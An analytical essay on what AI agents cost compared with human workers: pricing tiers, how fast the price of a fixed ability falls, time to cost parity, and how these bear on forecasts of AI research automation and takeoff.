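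A user in a hurry can instead start several attempts at the same task at once. For the agent in the earlier example, four attempts would cost 12% of the human price and, if their outcomes were independent, give a 94% chance of at least one success within a fifth of the human's time. The real chance would be lower because agents often fail the same tasks repeatedly.

### Paying for faster service

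AI companies sell the same model at different speeds. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and that a fast mode writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a wider range of options for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Service | Price per million tokens written | Compared with standard |
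|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 times |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 times |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 times |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 times |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 times |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 times |

The slower services suit jobs that need few steps. If an agent sent 28 requests one after another and each took the full two hours, the run would last more than two days.

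The clearest speed figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Fast mode runs it up to 2.5 times faster than standard. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds up to 14 times faster, or 750 tokens per second, on chips from Cerebras. The table below applies these speeds and the price multiples for GPT-6.2 Astra to the six-minute run from Sun and colleagues. The last column uses METR's rate for an engineer.

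| Service | Model charges | Full cost at $33.54 an hour | Full cost at $143.61 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1.24 | $4.62 | $15.71 |
| Fast | $2.48 | $3.83 | $8.27 |
| Ultrafast at 3 times the price | $3.72 | $3.96 | $4.75 |
| Ultrafast at 6 times the price | $7.44 | $7.68 | $8.47 |

On this run, Fast mode is worth its price if the user has to wait and their time costs more than about $21 an hour. Ultrafast, at six times the standard price, is a better buy than Fast only if the user's time costs more than about $150 an hour. If nobody is waiting, paying for speed only adds to the cost. Anthropic similarly recommends fast mode for interactive work such as live debugging and standard speed for long tasks that the agent does alone.

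These are the maximum speeds, and they apply only to writing. Anthropic's *Fast mode* notes that the gain is mainly in tokens per second, not in the delay before the first token. In the nine-minute run described earlier, writing 2.5 times faster would cut the total to about six minutes, making the agent 1.5 times faster at twice the price. Tool time adds the same amount to every row of the table above, so it reduces the percentage savings but not the dollar savings.

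### Working around the clock

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, out of 8,760. An agent that worked at human speed without stopping would do about 4.4 years of human work in a year. At five times human speed, it would do about 22 years' worth.

Having to wait for people removes most of this advantage. Suppose the work consists of two-hour pieces, each of which depends on the last, and a person spends ten minutes checking each one during office hours. The agent needs 24 minutes per piece, or 34 with the check. Over the year, it is then only about 3.5 times as fast as an employee, or 1.8 times if half of its attempts fail. At night, the agent would soon run out of checked work to build on.

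Speed could matter for takeoff even if agents cost as much as people. Suppose a research project has ten steps, each of which takes 200 hours of human work and depends on the result of the one before. People would need a year to finish it. Agents that could work without supervision and do 22 times as much in a year as a person would need about 17 days, at the same total cost. Hiring more people might shorten each step, but the steps would still have to be done in order.

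Experiments would again limit the gain. If each step also needed five weeks of computing, which runs day and night for both people and agents, the project would take people about two years and agents about one. With enough extra chips, some of those experiments could run at the same time. In AI research, finishing a step sooner can also speed up later steps, because the step may produce a better agent to do them.

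## How fast the price of a given ability falls

Each cost ratio so far describes one model at one date. Over time, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly, but the cost of using the best available model can rise.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

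The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises, because a new record often takes much more computing than the old one. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper in a year, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, while reaching the old score costs a tenth of what it did before.

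An agent that takes on longer tasks can cost more to run without its cost ratio rising. But the questions in a fixed benchmark don't get longer, so the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured reflects heavier spending on the same questions.

The researchers also estimated how much of the progress came with that spending. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, scores of the most cost-effective models improved about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software. Holding cost constant made almost no difference among the seven models that set GPQA records, but that sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

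### Epoch's 2025 estimate

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for models that reached a given benchmark score. For each of six benchmarks, it took scores that had once been records, such as GPT-4's, and found each later model that matched the score at a lower price than any before it. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

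The top of that range, 900-fold a year, comes from very little data. It appears to be the trend in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which is based on four models released between May and December 2024. The price fell from $7.50 per million tokens to $0.12, or about 60-fold in seven months, and the trend line extends that pace to a full year. The largest fall in the data, for matching GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test, was about 860-fold and took almost three years, which is roughly tenfold a year.

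Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its analysis because they produce so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. It also warned that developers may train on benchmark questions or tune models to them, which would make cheap models look better than they are. It has since said that, for these reasons, the analysis isn't ideal evidence.

### Counting the tokens

Gundlach and colleagues instead multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used to run the whole benchmark, so a model that thinks at length costs more. They recovered old prices from archived web pages and fitted

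log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*

Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of *e*^(−β₂) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Annual fall, cost-effective models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
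|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Of the three benchmarks, the software benchmark is the closest to an agent's work, but its estimate is by far the weakest. The estimate is based on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that the price rose.

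The price also fell faster for higher scores on GPQA, by 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Recent abilities therefore seem to get cheaper much faster than old ones.

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Among these models, the price of a fixed score fell about 4.6-fold a year, while hardware costs fell about 30% a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, better models and software account for a roughly 3-fold fall each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this 3-fold figure half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress, and notes that it is close to the rate at which training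 has become more efficient.

### Estimates from 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch in September 2026, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Its summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), reports a fall of 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. In early 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question.

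CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives an even faster fall, about 30-fold in a year, based on Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task.

Two economics papers from late 2026 find much slower falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a hedonic index, which statisticians use for products such as computers whose quality changes quickly. It fits

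log *p* = α + β · θ + δ*ₜ*

where *p* is a model's price per token, θ is its ability as estimated from benchmark scores, and δ*ₜ* tracks how the price of a fixed ability changes from month to month. Zhu's main estimate is a fall of about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Other reasonable choices of benchmarks and of corrections for measurement error give 1.4- to 2.4-fold. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used a similar method but gave more weight to models that people used more. They found a fall of 71% a year, or 3.4-fold.

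| Source | Price measured | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token for a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost of a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token at a given ability, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
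| Zhu | Price per token at a given ability, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The large rates of decline track the lowest price of reaching a given score, while the hedonic indexes measure prices across the whole market. Zhu's index also values extra ability at its market price, which is low. At the median estimate, a model one standard deviation more able costs only about 75% more. The index therefore shows only a moderate fall when new models are much more able but cost about the same as the old ones.

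That doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price of any model above a fixed level of ability, much as Epoch did, and found that it fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. This may be partly because a price per token doesn't include any savings from models that need fewer tokens. The starting point also matters, because in January 2025 only 14 models in the data were above the lower of Zhu's two thresholds, and seven were above the higher one.

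For an employer who wants a particular job done as cheaply as possible, the right measure is the lowest cost per task, so the estimates from Gundlach and colleagues and from Roodman and Bye are more relevant. But their benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so the 5- to 13-fold rate is less certain for work that takes an agent hours.

Token prices by themselves have fallen fairly slowly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-3's $60 per million tokens in 2020 with $1 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, a fall of about half each year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Most of the fall in the price of a fixed ability comes from new models that do more for each dollar.

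Existing models rarely get cheaper. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks they observed, and Zhu found that half of the total decline came in two months when cheap new models appeared. A company running an agent therefore gets almost none of the saving until it switches models.

### Epoch's reply to Ord

Ord, whose hourly-cost analysis suggested that agents might be getting more expensive, also argues that current training methods create a lasting cost for users. Companies increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Ord thinks this helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Users pay for those outputs every time they run the model, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers.

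Epoch AI agreed with much of this in a February 2026 reply. It accepted that reinforcement learning unlocks harder tasks largely by letting models work for longer, and that those tasks often need more steps. It also accepted that when a model can already solve a task with enough computing, spending more at run time often seems more efficient than spending more on reinforcement learning. The cost to users can therefore be substantial in the short run.

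Epoch's main objection is that the same ability soon becomes cheaper. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning, a technique called distillation. They can also train models to reason more concisely, and software and chips keep improving.

Epoch gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used roughly 43 million output tokens to reach about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same. This was about a 9-fold reduction in tokens, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price fell about 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year. Epoch put the general trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year, and Roodman's later figure of 13-fold is a little above that range.

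The reply also questions Ord's low estimate of the gains from reinforcement learning. Ord compared two panels of a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computing power at run time raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. If the training curve is half as steep, matching the run-time gain takes 10,000 (100²) times as much training.

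Epoch considers the chart weak evidence, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and the slopes are based on only a few points. Ord's estimate also depends heavily on the slope. Epoch cites a study in which a better training method more than doubled the slope, though with much less computing than OpenAI used. A similar change to o1's curve would reduce the 10,000 to 100. But Ord also checked his estimate against o3 and GPT-5 and found similar results.

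I put more weight on Epoch's point about persistence than on either side's reading of the o1 chart, because several independent datasets show the price of a fixed score falling. But Ord's concern still applies to anyone who needs the newest ability as soon as it exists, because the cheaper version comes later and they have to pay the frontier price each time.

### How long until cost parity

The length of that wait depends on the starting cost and the rate of the fall. Suppose an agent's cost per success is *m* times human pay when it first becomes able to do a task, and the price falls *f*-fold each year. After *t* years the cost is *m* / *f*^*t* times human pay. It reaches parity when *f*^*t* = *m*, so

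*t* = log *m* / log *f*

| Annual fall in price | Starts at 2 times human pay | Starts at 10 times | Starts at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 16 months | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 13-fold | 3 months | 11 months | 1.8 years |

The time a price premium takes to disappear grows only with the logarithm of its size, so even a large premium disappears fairly soon if prices fall quickly. In a hypothetical example from Epoch, an AI first becomes able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If the price falls 10-fold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. By Ord's figure, o3 at its full horizon cost nearly three times as much as a human. That premium would disappear in about six months if prices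 fell 10-fold a year, and in about a year if they fell 3-fold.

If *m* is 1 or less, there is no wait. Successful runs near agents' horizons have typically cost about 3% of human pay, so for most abilities in METR's tests, agents seem to have cost less than humans from the start, even after allowing for failures.

The rate also slows over time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If the rate slows smoothly between those two figures, the cost falls tenfold in about seven months and a hundredfold in about a year and a half. At a constant rate of 13-fold a year, those falls would take 11 and 22 months.

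Checking the work lengthens the wait, because the reviewer's pay doesn't fall with token prices. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article made this point, predicting that the full price of finished, checked work would fall much more slowly than 13-fold. If checking costs a share *c* of the human price for each success, and *m* now covers only the cost of running the agent, parity comes at

*t* = log( *m* / (1 − *c*) ) / log *f*

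In GDPval, reviewing GPT-5's work cost 24% of the professional's price per attempt, or 61% per success at its 39% win rate. With that much checking, an agent that costs ten times the human's price to run would take 17 months to reach parity if its running cost fell tenfold a year (*f* = 10), compared with 12 months without checking. If checking costs at least as much per success as the human's work (*c* ≥ 1), the agent never reaches parity, however cheap its tokens become.

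### What could slow the fall

Zhu's index rose by an estimated 5% or so between January and July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%. A pause of this length in the index's decline isn't strong evidence of a lasting slowdown, because the index drops mainly when cheap models arrive. GPT-5.6 Luna came out in July, at the end of the period, and GPT-6.2 Sol later matched GPT-6 Astra at a fraction of the cost.

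Scarce hardware is a more obvious reason for concern. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a survey in which contract prices for memory chips rose 80 to 90% in one quarter going into early 2026. It also cites a forecast that the shortage will last until 2030, made by the chairman of SK Group, the parent of memory maker SK Hynix. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reported in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

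More expensive hardware would slow the fall in price but not stop it. A 10-fold annual fall that includes a 30% saving on hardware would become 7-fold if hardware stopped getting cheaper, and a tenfold premium would take 14 months to disappear instead of 12. If hardware costs rose by half each year, the fall would be about 4.7-fold and the premium would take 18 months to disappear. Better hardware design may offset some of the shortage. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate.

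But a shortage of chips can affect prices more than costs. A company whose chips are all in use has little reason to lower its prices, even if each task takes less computing than before.

AI companies can also charge less than their models cost to run. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that investors are paying for part of the decline in prices, since AI companies make large losses. Zhang and colleagues found that the makers of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their promotional launch prices once customers had adopted the models. If every price were half the cost of running the model, ending the subsidy would double prices once. That would delay parity by less than four months if prices were falling 10-fold a year, and by almost eight months if they were falling 3-fold.

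Shrinking margins would have a similar one-time effect in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on AIME fell 11.7-fold a year among all cost-effective models but 4.7-fold among the open-weight ones. If falling margins explain much of that gap, the faster rate can't continue once companies charge close to cost. Epoch looked for falling margins in its 2025 analysis and found no clear evidence of them.

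Longer reasoning could cancel some of the savings too. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant because newer models used more computing as they improved. Zhu couldn't establish a decline in the price per completed task, but this is weak evidence about the trend, since Zhu had token counts only from mid-2026 and had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens.

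Small models may also match large ones on benchmarks without matching them on long jobs. Epoch acknowledges that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that models below some size may never make good general agents. GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, which came out eleven weeks earlier. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on seven of ten benchmarks of agent and professional work. But on a test of recalling details from very long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. An agent needs that kind of recall to work from a record of hundreds of earlier steps, so the price of completing week-long tasks may fall more slowly than the price of answering exam questions.

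## Whether takeoff should be tracked at human cost

Instead of plotting the longest tasks that agents complete at any cost, forecasters could plot the longest ones they complete for no more than a person would charge. If *w* is a person's hourly pay and *r* is the highest cost ratio allowed, an agent's horizon at that limit is the largest task length *t* for which

*P*( success and cost ≤ *r* · *w* · *t* ) ≥ 1/2

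This is the affordable horizon, and the proposal sets *r* to 1. For each date, the chart would show the longest affordable horizon any agent had reached.

One model can have very different horizons at different limits. The numbers in this table are invented, with human pay at $150 an hour.

| Spending limit | Horizon | Human price of a task that long | Most the agent may spend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
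| 1/32 of human pay | 2 h | $300 | $9 |
| Human pay | 6 h | $900 | $900 |
| 10 times human pay | 8 h | $1,200 | $12,000 |

If horizons double every four months, the line at human cost would trail the line at ten times human cost by less than two months. The line at 1/32 of human pay would trail it by eight months. A constant lag delays when agents reach a given horizon but doesn't change how fast horizons grow, so the lag affects forecasts of takeoff speed only if it grows or shrinks.

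*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It sets an AI's budget for a whole benchmark using a rule called human cost parity. The rule adds up the human prices of the cheapest questions, counting as many questions as the AI solved. For each question the AI missed, it adds the highest price in that group. If people would charge $10, $20, $50 and $400 for four questions and the AI solves any two, its budget is $10 + $20 + $20 + $20, or $70. The budget would be the same if one of those two were the $400 question, so the rule disadvantages systems whose strengths differ from people's.

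### Why price might belong on the chart

Employers won't replace many workers with agents that cost more than the workers do. Ord compares the most expensive agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

A chart without a spending limit could hide how much of the progress comes from heavier spending. Suppose the reported horizon doubles every four months, agents' spending per hour of human work rises 32-fold every 18 months, and spending 1% more per hour lengthens the horizon by 0.3%. Better models alone would then double the horizon every six months rather than every four.

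| Time | Spending as a multiple of human pay | Reported horizon | Horizon at human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/32 | 2 h | 5.7 h |
| After 18 months | 1 | 45 h | 45 h |
| After 3 years | 32 | 1,024 h | 362 h |

For the first 18 months, agents can do longer tasks at human cost than the chart shows. By the end of the third year, the reported horizon is nine months ahead of the horizon at human cost, and the gap is still growing.

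A limit set at human pay would reveal the slower doubling from the start only if evaluators let agents spend that much. Applying the limit to existing runs wouldn't reveal it in the first 18 months, because no run in that period costs more than a person. A lower limit, such as 1/32 of human pay, would reveal it immediately. Tracking takeoff at human cost therefore gives little warning of rising spending unless evaluators run agents with that budget.

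### Why the two lines may nearly coincide

METR's runs look quite different from this example. Successful runs near agents' horizons have cost about 3% of human pay, with no upward trend, and horizons have grown about as fast under strict spending limits as without them. If an agent reaches a two-hour horizon at 3% of human pay, its horizon at human cost must be at least two hours, so letting it spend more would, if anything, make forecast dates earlier.

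Lifland and Jurkovic reached a similar view in 2025. They counted a task only if the AI did it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person, and said this requirement wouldn't change METR's results. By their rough reading of METR's data, agents were about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, and about 5 times faster.

They also guessed that an agent that succeeded 40% of the time within human cost and speed would reach only about 45 to 50% if it could take ten times as long. On METR's average slope, that would make its horizon 27 to 60% longer, a lead of one to three months if horizons double every four months. Newer models probably gain more, since AISI found that they make better use of large budgets.

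This reply is convincing about what the agent itself costs on tasks with automatic scoring. It is weaker for ordinary work, where checking the output can cost more than running the agent. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use agents, people had to step in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A cost ratio based on tokens leaves out the cost of that help.

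The claim that more spending can only bring dates forward also applies only to each date separately. If rising spending produced some of the past growth, growth would slow once agents reached the spending limit, as in the example. The flat cost ratio is good evidence that rising spending didn't drive growth for the models it covers, but there is much less data on agents with week-long horizons.

### When human cost is the wrong limit

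AI developers might pay more than human cost for work that speeds up their own research. Suppose a 1% efficiency gain would save a developer $1 million on its next training run. People might find that gain for $2,500, METR's estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun, but the developer may have no qualified people to spare. It would then be willing to pay $25,000, ten times the human cost, for an agent to find it.

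By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At METR's rate, an engineer's eight-hour day costs about $1,150, so at those prices the agents used by each of the top tenth of researchers cost at least six times as much as an engineer. This doesn't show that OpenAI pays more than human cost for any particular task, because those agents may do the work of more than six people and presumably cost OpenAI less to run than the customer price.

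Human cost is an even worse spending limit for tests of dangerous abilities. An attack on a computer network that takes experts 100 hours would cost $15,000 at $150 an hour. Many governments and some criminal groups could still afford an agent that cost ten times as much. They might prefer it, since a hired expert could refuse or go to the police. Safety evaluators therefore need to know what agents can do with a large budget before the price falls.

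The limit also changes with wages. An agent that costs $20 for each hour of human work costs 13% as much as a programmer who earns $150 an hour, but 133% as much as one who earns $15 in another country. It could meet the limit in one country and miss it in the other. If competition from agents then cut the first programmer's pay to $30, the cost ratio would rise from 13% to 67% without any change in the agent. The line on the chart could fall while agents improved. Fixing wages at their 2025 level would prevent this, but employers could no longer use the chart to see whether an agent saves them money.

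METR's human price understates the value of some long tasks, but this matters mainly when a company can't find people to do the work, or when an agent would finish much sooner. The price grows in proportion to length, so a 200-hour project counts as 100 times as valuable as a two-hour one, even if the project might produce a new drug and the short tasks might not. However valuable the drug is, a company that can hire people to find it for $30,000 has no reason to pay an agent $60,000 for the same result.

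A comparison with people also stops being useful once agents are better at everything. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo gives one natural definition of a horizon, under which AI is the better choice for coding tasks much shorter than the horizon and people are better for tasks much longer. An AI that beats people at every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. This is one reason the group prefers a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

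The horizon in the formula above, by contrast, stays finite as long as agents fail at least half of some very long tasks. But once agents cost far less than people at every task length, the spending limit has no effect and the line is the same as METR's. METR notes that if agents beat people at every budget across frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. A comparison with human cost could therefore help date the start of takeoff but would be of little use for measuring its speed after that.

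### How many agents the chips can run

A price per task tells a buyer what one more task costs. It doesn't tell anyone how many agents the world's chips could run if every employer wanted them. The assumptions in this example are invented:

- The world has one million chips that can run the best agents, and 40% of them are free to do so.
- Each agent needs a whole chip, which rents for $3 an hour.
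- Agents work without stopping at five times human speed, and half of their attempts fail.
- 100 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year for $150 an hour, do work that agents could do.

After accounting for failures, each agent completes 2.5 hours of human work per hour, at $1.20 per hour of human work, which is less than 1% of human pay. Over a year, each agent does the work of about 11 people, so all 400,000 agents do the work of 4.4 million. A chart that tracked takeoff at human cost would show that agents can do the job at a tiny fraction of the price, but there would be only enough agents to do about 4% of the work.

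The price wouldn't stay at $1.20 either, because employers would bid against each other for chips. An agent would remain cheaper than a person until chip rent reached $375 an hour, 125 times the original rent. Prices from tests that use a few chips can't show how far the price would rise if everyone bought at once.

More efficient software would raise the number of agents. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a takeoff with a fixed amount of computing, in which AI labor grows in proportion to the level of software. On that assumption, the agents in the example could do all the work once software became 23 times as efficient. That would take about 2.8 years if efficiency tripled each year, roughly the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for better models and software, or 1.4 years if it rose tenfold each year. New chips would shorten both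 times.

Automating AI research would take far fewer agents than automating the whole economy. In the example, about 90 chips could match the output of 1,000 engineers, if agents could do everything the engineers do. A shortage of chips would therefore stop agents from replacing most workers long before it stopped one developer from automating its engineering.

AI developers need chips for experiments as well as for running agents. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, tracks a similar split, between computing used to train AI and computing used to run it. OpenAI also says that computing limits research progress, and that this limit may matter more as agents remove others. If a developer has no spare chips, running an agent means giving up the experiment that those chips would otherwise have run.

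### What takeoff forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project's forecasts account for supply by setting a computing budget for each milestone. The main milestone in Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast was a superhuman coder. A company that had reached it could use 5% of its computing to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 engineers would need to run 30,000 agents. If each agent took a whole chip, the company would need 600,000 chips in total, since the agents would use only 5% of them.

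The forecasters estimated how long agents would take to become that fast and cheap after first matching people's coding ability, cost and speed. Lifland's median was 6.9 months, Jurkovic's was 6, and a group of professional forecasters gave 13.5 months. Jurkovic expected the first capable systems to cost 10 to 100 times too much, but thought developers might keep costs low throughout.

Lifland later realized that his estimate was wrong because he should have converted the number of agents and their speed into a single amount of labor. If a speedup is worth its square in extra workers, 30 times as many agents working 30 times as fast provide 30 × 30², or 27,000, times as much labor. His corrected estimates were 0.7 years using RE-Bench data and 1.9 years using Epoch's price data.

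The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced this with easier milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Computing it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Match all of a developer's human coders working without AI | 5% of the developer's |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also match the judgment of a research staff as good as the top researcher | 1% of the developer's for that judgment |
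| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs, and do any 10% of them at once | Half of American AI computing |

None of these milestones requires an agent to cost less than a person. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and has 1,000 coders. An Automated Coder could use $500 million of that computing, or $500,000 for each coder it replaced. At $150 an hour, a coder costs $300,000 a year, so the AI could reach the milestone while costing 1.7 times as much as the coders. Allowing this makes sense for research, where a developer may care more about the share of its chips the AI uses than about wages.

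These forecasts used METR's time horizons to date the first milestone, but the horizon required for it was very uncertain. In 2025, Lifland's median estimate of the horizon required for a superhuman coder was ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. If horizons doubled every four months, they would take about four and a half years to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster cut the requirement for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which moves the date six or seven months earlier at the doubling times used there. The difference between a line at human cost and a line at ten times human cost is only a month or two, which is minor by comparison.

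Other forecasts leave out the number of agents. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes human labor limits research because people work more slowly than AI. On that assumption, running more agents adds little unless they can take over more of the work.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had begun to rely less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be. They added forecasts based on AI developers' revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies), and gave uplift the most weight.

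In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down.

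### Other ways to track takeoff

Plotting each model's time horizon against spending would avoid having to choose one spending limit. Employers could read off the horizon at their local wage, and safety evaluators could look at the horizon at the highest spending levels. The curves would also show whether newer models depend on heavier spending. But they would require many more runs, with agents that know their budgets, and would have the same weaknesses as the time horizon itself. METR observes that the lack of a budget matters less when agents stop improving well below human cost. For those models, a curve would add little to METR's current figure.

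The expenditure horizon is a better test of whether a developer should hire people or run agents, because it counts the cost of experiments. But it needs a starting point that is early enough that agents hadn't yet made many of the easy improvements, and recent enough that the models weren't trained on later work. As agents contribute more and models learn from newer data, fewer starting points will meet both conditions. The results also apply only to problems with a clear score, which excludes much of AI research.

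How much AI speeds up research is the measure closest to what takeoff forecasts predict. It covers people working with agents, and it reflects limited chip supply, since a developer that gives agents too many chips has fewer for experiments. A speed-up in overall progress is also stronger evidence than the same speed-up in staff productivity, because progress depends on experiments as well as labor.

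A reliable figure is hard to get. The August update uses a simple formula in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. The table changes only his estimate of current uplift.

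| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

METR thinks its study understates the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overstate it. The two dates are 20 months apart, which is far longer than the likely gap between horizons at human cost and at ten times human cost. The revenue method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses figures that are easier to check, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

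METR bases its estimate for Anthropic on the models' actual progress, so it doesn't rely on what staff say about their own speed. But that progress is visible only after the research is done, and METR still had to guess how much of it to credit to AI, which it put at about 80%. If that share applies on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold, at the central estimate, and 1.2- to 2.4-fold across METR's plausible range.
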